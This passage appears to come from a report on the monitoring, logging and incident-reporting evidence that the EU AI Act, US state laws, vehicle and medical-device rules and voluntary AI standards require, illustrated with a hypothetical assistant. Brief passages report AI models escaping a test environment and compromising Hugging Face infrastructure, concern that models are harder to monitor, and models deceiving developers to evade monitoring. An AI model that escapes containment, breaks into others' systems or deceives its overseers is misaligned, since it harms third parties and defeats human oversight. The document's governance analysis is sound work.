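A client could still make ACME's assistant high-risk by changing its purpose, for example if a shop started using it to summarise and rank job applications. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a customer that makes such a change takes over the provider's duties. The shop would then be both provider and deployer. ACME would have to give it documentation, technical access and a list of known faults, unless ACME had clearly specified that nobody was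 to turn the assistant into a high-risk system.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks applies, and they have to document that decision. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Ranking applicants by their personal details almost certainly counts as profiling, which would prevent the shop from using the exemption.

### Logs under the AI Act

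Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. It lists the purposes of the log, such as identifying risks and supporting post-market monitoring, but names specific fields only for remote biometric identification. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For the shop's hiring tool, the Act doesn't specify whether the log must include the recruiter's final decision. The draft standard EN 18229-1 may provide some of this detail.

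Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs for at least six months. ACME's 180-day rule would fall short of this, by four days for the entries of 15 July. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control. If the hiring tool runs on ACME's servers, the shop may control no logs, and ACME is no longer the provider, so perhaps neither has to keep them. The shop can address this in the written agreement that Article 25 requires between a provider and its suppliers, which must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added fines for companies that break this duty. But the agreement helps only if it mentions log retention, and a small shop may not think to ask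 for that.

| Record | Who holds it | Who may demand it | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | National authority, on a reasoned request to the provider | Six months |
| Technical documentation, including the monitoring plan | Provider | National authorities | 10 years from the system's release |
| Quality management documents | Provider | National authorities | 10 years from the system's release |
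| Monitoring data | Provider | National authority, as far as it needs the data to check conformity | No separate period |
| Serious-incident report | Provider and national authority | The authority receives it without asking | No separate period |

The gap between six months and ten years matters to anyone who complains late. Two years after a rejection, an authority could still read what the shop planned to monitor, but the log of the rejection might be gone. The ten years start when the system is released, so they can end while people are still using it.

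The table omits rejected applicants because the Act gives them no right to the log, but they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain records through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products on sale.

That authority can do more than request documents. EU product law lets it make unannounced inspections and acquire products under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets it use these powers remotely. An inspector could therefore send the hiring tool invented applications and later ask for the matching log entries, much as ACME's client could with invented customers.

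### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so the provider cannot simply wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. But police forces that use a system don't have to give the provider sensitive operational data, so the provider may know least about some of the most consequential uses.

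The article sets no metric, sample size or threshold. Article 9 is stricter about testing, which must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand. The shop might therefore have to set a maximum error rate for its tests but none for monitoring real applications. The instructions for use must at least state the system's accuracy, so the shop has one claim to check through monitoring.

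Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A hiring tool is most likely to cause the last of these, for example by rejecting older applicants unfairly. The shop would have to compare rejection rates across many applicants to detect this, because no single log entry would show the pattern.

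The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete, which makes the short deadlines easier to meet.

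A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the software better than the log, because Article 73 doesn't expressly require the shop to suspend automatic log deletion during the investigation.

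The deadlines also start only when someone notices the incident. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, so if a 15-day rule of this kind had applied, the 15 days would have started only on day 72. Article 72 is therefore the more important of the two duties, because it requires the provider to look for problems.

The provider has little official help with either article so far. The European Commission was due to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November. The draft is meant to align EU reports with the OECD's common framework for AI incidents (European Commission, 2025). The Commission had still not published the final version in late July 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum.

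### From monitoring to conformity assessment

Monitoring records contribute to a system's formal approval in several ways. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. As part of risk management, the provider must evaluate any new risks that monitoring results reveal. The provider's quality management system must include procedures for monitoring, incident reports and record-keeping, and state which managers and staff are responsible for each.

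Conformity assessment brings these documents together before release. Most providers of the systems listed in Annex III, which include hiring tools, assess themselves. They check their quality management system and technical documentation, and verify that their monitoring is consistent with that documentation. Among Annex III systems, an outside "notified body" currently has a role only for biometric systems. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body.

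A new system has no operating evidence at this stage, so the assessment can cover the shop's monitoring plan but not the results. After release, a notified body periodically audits the quality management systems it has approved. If a provider assessed itself, no outsider routinely checks its monitoring, though an authority may choose to. ACME's invented specification under the ETSI method would produce a result every week, whereas under the Act an outsider could have only a plan written before launch.

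A substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, requires a new assessment. Providers can avoid repeated assessments by describing planned changes in advance. If the shop's supplier replaces the model without telling it, the shop needs the model identifier in its log to discover that it may have to assess the system again.

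### When the EU duties begin

The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union regulation in force since 27 July, postponed them, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by the product laws in Annex I.

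The regulation also replaced a binding template for monitoring plans, due in February 2026, with guidance that includes a voluntary template. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) places this guidance in September 2027, and it is due by the 2nd. Providers of Annex III systems will then have three months to use it. The flexibility is useful for small companies, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans without a common template.

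Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from a tracker of digital laws, lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable to some product-related systems since 2 August 2026. The wording of Article 113 supports this date. The old version postponed the classification of product-related systems and "the corresponding obligations", a phrase broad enough to include monitoring and incident reports. The new version postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date applies to them. The same reasoning would apply to hiring tools and everything else in Annex III.

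But both articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. Article 72 also requires providers to evaluate compliance with requirements that do not yet apply, under a plan that is part of documentation they do not yet have to write. Article 111 removes most of the remaining doubt about whether these duties apply yet, because it applies the Act to a high-risk system released before the Chapter III date only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards.

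The tracker's formal date is therefore correct, but the two articles have no practical effect on these products yet. A manufacturer of an AI-enabled lift does not have to file an Article 73 report in December 2026. A court could still disagree, because Article 113 doesn't expressly postpone the two articles.

Article 111 will also exempt some systems from these duties for years. If a company lawfully releases one unit of a system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical units under the old rules. Software that changes every month will probably lose this exemption sooner than a machine that never changes, depending on how authorities interpret a "significant" change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

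The July regulation moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI Act applies mainly through other product laws. The Commission must write corresponding duties on quality management, logs, monitoring and incidents into the machinery rules. These duties must apply by 2 August 2028.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act regulates the most capable general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, protect it against theft and attack, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information "without undue delay".

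Article 55 contains no logging rule like Article 12, no retention period and no deadline in days. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this missing detail for companies that sign it, and others have to show compliance another way.

| Event | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Systemic-risk models, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
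| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Signatories also promise an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. They keep incident records for at least five years and their other safety documentation for at least ten. These retention periods suit slow investigations far better than the six months for high-risk systems, but they cover documentation about incidents and risks, not every conversation with the model.

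The code also calls for monitoring after release. Its suggested methods include user reports, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs, and checks of reasoning that the public cannot see. Signatories also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable model versions to help with this monitoring. This arrangement lets the evaluators test the models but does not let them inspect the companies' own incident records.

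The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles that the code requires a provider to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating assurance from ownership helps because the manager who owns a risk should not be the only person who reports on whether the company has it under control.

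Enforcement of these duties began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

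Article 2 of the Act may leave a gap, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company could argue that the Act does not cover an escape during an early test. This exclusion is hard to defend for AI agents, since an unreleased model can damage someone else's server as easily as a released one.

By November, the Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents suggests that the reports the Commission already had did not give that number.

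Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament. Its signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission can already demand documents about a model and evaluate it directly, so the remaining obstacle is largely a shortage of expert staff and equipment.

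The July regulation gave the AI Office further powers over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can now appoint outside auditors and order the company to provide access and explanations and to keep all data needed to assess compliance. An order to keep data could stop the automatic deletion that threatens many investigations. ACME rents its model, so a national authority would supervise its assistant instead.

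### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, review it every year, and publish important changes within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

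Developers may redact trade secrets and security details in these documents. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, which lets California's attorney general compare it with the public version. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths after someone steals or tampers with a model or a developer loses control of one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring,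 if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition might not cover a model that breaks into another company's servers without injuring anyone.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework. The Paypers (2026), a payments news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A report filed within three days will usually contain less than one filed within 15 days, but it gives the state a chance to act while the incident is still happening.

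Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Unlike the other two, it requires large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law with this requirement. The audit's value for monitoring evidence will depend heavily on whether auditors can see the underlying records as well as the published framework.

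None of these requirements covers ACME, and few cover ordinary faults. If a model gave wrong medical advice to thousands of people without causing what the laws define as a catastrophe, it might never appear in a critical incident report. The three laws require evidence about rare, extreme risks, and a long record without failures proves less about those risks than about common ones.

### Automated driving

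Vehicle regulators started asking for operating evidence earlier. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. Before approving such a system, an authority or its technical service examines the manufacturer's safety analysis, the processes behind it, and the car's performance in tests.

Each car must also have a data recorder. It logs when the driving system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or suffers a severe failure. Every entry has a time and a reason code, and the software version must be identifiable. The regulation requires the data to be protected against manipulation, including deletion, and to remain retrievable after a serious crash. The recorder must also signal to the driving system that it is working, which helps to reveal gaps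 in the record as they occur.

These entries could show whether the human or the system was driving, but they would rarely show why the system made a mistake. For example, a list of mode changes would not have been enough to explain the Cruise crash.

After approval, the manufacturer still has to monitor safety-relevant incidents on the road and report critical ones to the authority that approved the system. A crash in one country can therefore lead to a correction in every car of that type.

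In January 2026, a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving systems in general. The rules combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, physical tests, and monitoring and reporting in service. Their benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, which is a higher standard than the mix of drivers Waymo used in its published comparison. The United States is not a party to the UN agreement under which such systems are approved, so US rules govern Waymo's cars there.

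The UN approach comes closest to combining a safety case with records from use, but few AI regulators yet have as much experience with language models as type-approval authorities have with cars.

### AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies its general device rules to AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again. If the problem needs urgent action to prevent substantial harm to the public, the limit is five working days. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

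The manufacturer must keep its file on each event for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. Many of the reports go into a public database. The FDA warns against using the database to calculate how often devices fail, because many events go unreported and the reports do not include how often people use each device.

AI makes underreporting worse. If the software and the doctor both miss a stroke, the hospital may record a difficult diagnosis and never suspect the device. Someone would have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses to find the error rate. The reporting rules do not require this comparison for every device, although the FDA can order a study after release for some. In draft guidance in January 2025, the agency encouraged manufacturers of AI devices to submit plans for monitoring performance.

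Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can also submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA with its device. The plan lists intended changes, the tests each change must pass and the likely effects on patients. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain a hospital system on scans from a new type of scanner if the system then met the plan's accuracy target.

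### Completeness and integrity

The AI Act does not require a provider to prove that its operating log is complete or unaltered. Article 12 has no rule on hash chains, outside timestamps or any other form of tamper evidence. Article 15 requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but the person with the most reason to change a log may work for the provider. The technical documentation must include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, but the Act has no equivalent rule for operating logs.

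The Act punishes companies that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). This should discourage companies from deleting records, as should SB 53's ban on false statements, but only if an authority has some independent way to discover the deletion. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 requires tamper-evident records of incidents, and the code of practice leaves the company to find and count the incidents itself.

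UN Regulation No. 157 requires integrity through its rule against manipulation of the recorder. The signal that the recorder is working also gives some evidence of completeness, but it cannot prove that the software sent every event to the recorder.

The FDA requires manufacturers to protect the integrity of their quality records. Its rule on electronic records also requires automatic audit trails that preserve earlier entries, but since 2003 the agency has generally chosen not to enforce that part. Inspectors can partly check completeness by comparing a manufacturer's complaint files with the reports it sent. This can reveal a complaint that the manufacturer failed to report, but not a missed stroke that nobody complained about. These rules cover the manufacturer's files and do not require the device to log every scan it reads.

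| Duty | Record | Recipient | Independent check | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: logging | Automatic event log | National authority, on request | No routine check of the log | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring | Monitoring plan and data | National authority, on request | Notified body for some systems; otherwise none by routine | In practice, the same dates |
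| AI Act, Article 73: incidents | Serious-incident report | National authority | Authority can investigate | In practice, the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55: systemic-risk models | Evaluations and incident reports | AI Office | AI Office can demand documents and test the model | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Framework, model reports and incident reports | Public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents | None required | January 2026 |
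| New York RAISE Act | Framework and incident reports | Public; state authorities for incidents | None required | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and the evidence auditors examine | Public for the framework; auditors for the evidence | Annual audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Data recorder, safety analysis and incident reports | Approval authority | Authority or technical service, before approval | January 2021 |
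| US medical device rules | Event files and incident reports | FDA; many reports become public | FDA inspections | Already in force |

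## What voluntary standards and frameworks ask for

Business clients can demand evidence that no law requires. A large retailer might refuse to give ACME the contract for its support desk until ACME holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes that direct how an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI.

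### Measurement, internal audit and review

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), an identical Indian edition of the standard, has only short clauses on monitoring. Under clause 9.1, the organisation decides what to measure, how and how often to measure it, and when to analyse the results. The methods must "ensure valid results", and the organisation must keep evidence of those results. The clause sets no metric, limit or sample size. ACME could therefore choose a scanner that finds only 60 per cent of leaks, although an auditor could fairly ask what makes its results valid.

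Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. ACME can use its own staff as auditors if it selects them in a way that keeps the audit objective and impartial. The auditors check whether ACME follows both the standard and its own rules, and report to the relevant managers.

Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the system, also at planned intervals. The review must cover trends in monitoring results, audit results, and failures to meet requirements. A single "conformant" result for July would not show a trend, so ACME's directors would need the monthly leak rates.

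Clause 10.2 may be the most useful for ticket 48213. An organisation that finds a failure to meet a requirement must look for the cause and determine whether similar failures exist or could occur. ACME would therefore have to look for other replies that used the wrong order, not just apologise to one customer. A search of July's fallbacks would find the other eight.

### Controls for operation and logging

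Annex A of the standard lists controls that an organisation can adopt to reduce its risks. Several concern evidence from use:

| Control | What the organisation must do | What ACME could show |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.6, operation and monitoring | Define what continuing operation needs, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Monitoring plan and monthly leak rates |
| A.6.2.8, event logs | Decide in which phases of the system's life to keep logs, including at least the time when it is in use | The entries for ticket 48213 |
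| A.8.3, external reporting | Give people a way to report harm | The customer's complaint of 5 August |
| A.8.4, communication of incidents | Plan how to tell users about incidents | The plan, and any notices sent under it |
| A.10.2, responsibilities | Divide responsibilities among the organisation, its suppliers, partners and customers | The contract with the model supplier |

Most of the substance is in Annex B, which gives guidance on each control. An organisation should choose metrics and acceptable values for them, and consider how well the same work went without AI. ACME could compare the assistant's leak rate with that of support agents who write their own replies. The guidance also mentions deliberately introducing erroneous data to see how performance changes, which is similar to planting leaks to test a scanner.

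The guidance on logs is weaker. A log "can" include the time of each use, the data the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. The organisation should keep logs for as long as the intended use requires, within its own retention policy and any legal limits. ACME sets its own retention policy, so it would have little trouble complying with this guidance while still deleting scan evidence after 180 days.

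An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control. It records its choices, with reasons, in a "statement of applicability". A client who wants to know whether the certificate covers event logs therefore has to read that statement too.

### How a certifier tests the system

An initial audit has two stages. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then check whether it does what the documents describe. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certification company, lists the risk assessments, measurement plans, internal audits and management reviews that LRQA's auditors usually want to see. They also test a sample of controls in operation, particularly those that affect product quality where there are many products or users.

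The certifier also has to determine whether the organisation has achieved the objectives of its management system, according to NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which the Indian accreditation board uses to assess certifiers. The audit could therefore cover the leak rate directly if ACME adopts an objective such as "personal data in at most 0.5 per cent of drafts", which gives the auditors a figure to check. An objective such as "respect for customers' privacy" would give them no figure, and the standard requires measurable objectives only where practicable.

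LRQA warns its clients that an audit based on samples may miss problems, and NABCB's checklist requires every audit report to state that the auditors worked from a sample.

A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits. LRQA normally visits every six months. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial one, often two to five days. Six-monthly visits would suit ACME's 180-day retention rule better than yearly ones.

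### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifier

Almost any consultancy could issue a certificate, so clients need a way to tell good certifiers from bad ones. Quinn (2025) reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) hoped to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors when it announced its edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers of AI management systems. The concern is reasonable in a market this new, although BSI also sells standards and certificates.

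ISO/IEC (2025) sets strict rules on conflicts of interest. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work. NABCB's checklist adds that the people who did the audit may not decide on the certificate. The client still pays the certifier, however.

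Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent, four years' work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's work on AI systems, and 24 hours of relevant training. The team as a whole must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the responsible part of the management system. Because there are still few experienced AI auditors, the standard accepts three information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits for up to two years after 2025.

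Before the audit, the certifier has to ask whether the client will withhold any records as confidential. If the audit would be inadequate without those records, it cannot go ahead until the client grants access. This requirement is stronger than many voluntary arrangements with AI companies, but it covers only records that the client admits to having.

### A certificate for the organisation

The certificate covers ACME's management system, not the assistant. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ACME may not put the certifier's mark on the assistant or imply that the certifier approved it.

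A well-run company may keep its certificate while selling an assistant that leaks too much, if it notices the leaks, records them and works on a repair. An audit may also fail a badly run company whose assistant happens to work well. The certificate is relevant evidence that ACME has a working process for finding and correcting faults. It is only indirect evidence for a claim about version 1.4, so a client still needs the leak rate.

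The client also won't see much of what the auditors saw, because the rules in NABCB's checklist keep audit findings confidential unless ACME agrees to release them. The certifier keeps its own records for the current three-year cycle and one more, far longer than ACME keeps its scans.

### European adoption and the AI Act

On 13 March 2026, the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC (2023) as a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001, without changing the text. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. A certificate under the new name still does not demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act.

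Under the EU AI Act, systems that follow certain harmonised standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning they are presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. A standard gives this presumption only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which is a separate step from CEN's approval. On iTeh Standards, the catalogue entry for EN ISO/IEC 42001 lists no EU law, while the entry for the draft logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 lists the AI Act.

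The Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ in content. The Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, while the standard refers to the organisation's own policy. The Act's duties apply to particular systems, and an organisation can't exclude a duty by giving reasons in a statement of applicability. CEN and CENELEC therefore chose to write a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires. Under the certifiers' own rules, an audit of a management system "is not a legal compliance audit".

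ACME could still reuse much of its work if a client turned the assistant into a hiring tool. The internal audits, incident procedures and assigned responsibilities would all help with the Act's duties, but someone would have to check each duty separately.

### The NIST framework

The United States has a widely used alternative that does not involve certification. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve, under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes it as voluntary and non-binding.

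Three of the 72 outcomes bear most directly on monitoring evidence. Measure 2.4 calls for the organisation to monitor how the system functions and behaves in production. Measure 2.8 calls for it to examine and document risks to transparency and accountability. ACME might record the support desk's shared login under this outcome. Manage 4.1 calls for a working post-deployment plan that includes user feedback, ways to appeal against or override the system, incident response, recovery, changes and retirement.

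The framework's Measure 2.13 also calls for organisations to evaluate whether their metrics and measuring processes are effective, a step that many monitoring schemes lack. An organisation that took this seriously would test its scanner with planted leaks and report the detection rate.

NIST doesn't check whether anyone has achieved the outcomes, so a company that calls itself "aligned with NIST" has to supply the proof. The framework suggests writing a profile that describes the organisation's present position and its target. ACME could turn this into a table that lists, for each outcome, the supporting record, the person responsible, the date and any remaining gap. It could then hire an auditor to examine the table under ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard.

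The outcomes are too imprecise for the auditor to use as criteria, because almost any measurement, even one scan a year, would count as monitoring in production. ACME would first have to set its own frequency, method and limit, and the auditor would have to agree that these were suitable.

The table should also name the version of the framework, because NIST is revising it. The revision is partly a response to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics affects the outcomes on production monitoring, but other parts of the text and the numbering could change.

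### Britain's assurers and Singapore's toolkit

The British government has focused on assurance professionals. In its September 2025 roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance, it planned a consortium that would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for them, and work out what information they need from the companies they assess. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

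The roadmap does not call for monitoring records from AI companies or offer them a certificate. Its work on access to information could eventually matter more than the rest of the programme, because even a qualified assessor can't test a log if they are allowed to read only policies. Until the programme specifies particular records, it gives a British client nothing to request from ACME.

Singapore's AI Verify examines individual systems through process checks and technical tests. The government launched it in 2022 and released it as open-source software a year later. In the process checks, a company answers questions under 11 principles, such as accountability and human oversight, and points to documents that support its answers. In the technical tests, software runs the model on a test dataset and measures the model's fairness, robustness and explainability.

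A company can use a monitoring procedure to support an answer in AI Verify's process checks. The technical tests use data the company supplies rather than its operating log, so they produce the kind of evidence ACME had in June, before real customers used the assistant. The company can run all the checks and tests itself, and the resulting report has no pass mark. AI Verify doesn't guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias.

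The original technical tests in Singapore's AI Verify toolkit were designed for models that classify or predict, so they are a poor fit for an assistant that writes replies. Project Moonshot, a companion toolkit for language models, followed in 2024. In 2025, the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot used these outside testers for a single exercise, not for continuing surveillance.

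Singapore has also adopted the standard for certifiers, as *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (Singapore Standards, 2025). A company there could therefore hold an AI Verify report on one system and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the organisation behind it. Neither has to contain a failure rate measured in real use.

### Certificates for AI agents

Schemes for AI agents are newer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines standards, audits and insurance for AI agents, published a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. It requires a company to log the agent's activity to support incident investigations. Outside specialists must also test the agent at least every three months for problems such as harmful outputs, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. An independent auditor examines the evidence, and the certificate lasts a year.

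This scheme comes closer than ISO/IEC 42001 to answering the question a client usually asks, because its certificate covers a particular product. The quarterly tests also suit agents that change often, but they don't provide evidence from actual use. The link to insurance creates an incentive for accurate certification, though a certification business also gains from having more certified customers. It is not yet known whether certified agents fail less often.

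Other organisations are building places to test such systems. In November, the Responsible AI Institute (2026) announced its TrustX Assurance Lab, which it describes as an independent, vendor-neutral environment for testing the controls on autonomous AI. A test there could show whether ACME can stop an agent that exceeds its authority, but it would not by itself be a certificate or show how often the agent exceeds its authority at work.

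### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Record requested | Object assessed | Assessor | Frequency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Monitoring results, internal audits, management reviews; event logs if the organisation adopts that control | Management system | Certifier | Yearly, with a full audit every three years | Certificate |
| NIST framework | Monitoring plans, results and incident records, in no fixed form | Management of AI risks | None, unless the organisation appoints one | Organisation decides | None |
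| UK roadmap | None from AI companies | Assurance profession | None for AI systems | None set | None for AI systems |
| AI Verify | Process documents, model and test data; no operating log | One AI system | The company or a tester it chooses | Company decides | Report without a pass mark |
| AIUC-1 | Activity logs, policies and test results | One AI agent | Independent auditor and testers | Tests every three months, certificate yearly | Certificate |

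ISO/IEC 42001 does best on independence of source, one of the six tests of evidence. An outside auditor examines the records, and ISO/IEC 42006 bars that auditor from auditing work it advised on, but the monitoring results still come from the client. Under AI Verify and the NIST framework, one company can do the measuring, judging and reporting.

Which framework is relevant depends on the claim being made. AI Verify and AIUC-1 address how a particular system behaves, while ISO/IEC 42001 addresses how an organisation behaves. For claims about accuracy, the NIST framework's outcome on evaluating metrics is the most useful, followed by the requirement for "valid results" in clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. However, a company can satisfy the wording of either without publishing an error rate for its scanner.

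The schemes are all weak on completeness. They ask for logs or results, but none has a general rule that a company must compare its log with a record held by someone else, such as the model supplier's invoice. They are almost as weak on integrity. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to protect the documents and records their management system needs from loss of integrity, but it does not specify a method. Restricting access to a folder might therefore be enough, although a hash chain with an outside timestamp would give a client far better evidence.

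AIUC-1 is the most timely of the schemes with outside assessors. Weekly assessments under the ETSI method would be even more timely, and ACME could use their results as evidence for any of these schemes.

### Overlap and mapping

A company that sells in several countries may have to answer much the same question many times. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues named the complex policy landscape as an obstacle to monitoring. Even a single agency can ask organisations to use several frameworks. KPMG describes a preliminary NIST draft on cybersecurity for AI that NIST wants organisations to use together with two of its other frameworks.

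Some of the duplication is easy to avoid. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so one internal audit programme can cover all three. Certifiers may also combine their audits, as long as the AI parts remain identifiable in the report.

Crosswalks are tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST has published one between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. ACME can use it to work across both without starting afresh, since the July leak rate can support both clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST outcome on production monitoring. Singapore and NIST produced a similar table for AI Verify in 2023.

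A match in such a table shows that two requirements concern related subjects, but evidence for one may not satisfy the other. NIST's crosswalk pairs its outcome on the safe retirement of AI systems with ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on operation and monitoring. The published guidance covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support but doesn't mention retirement. A company that relied on the match could overlook what happens to its logs when it switches a system off.

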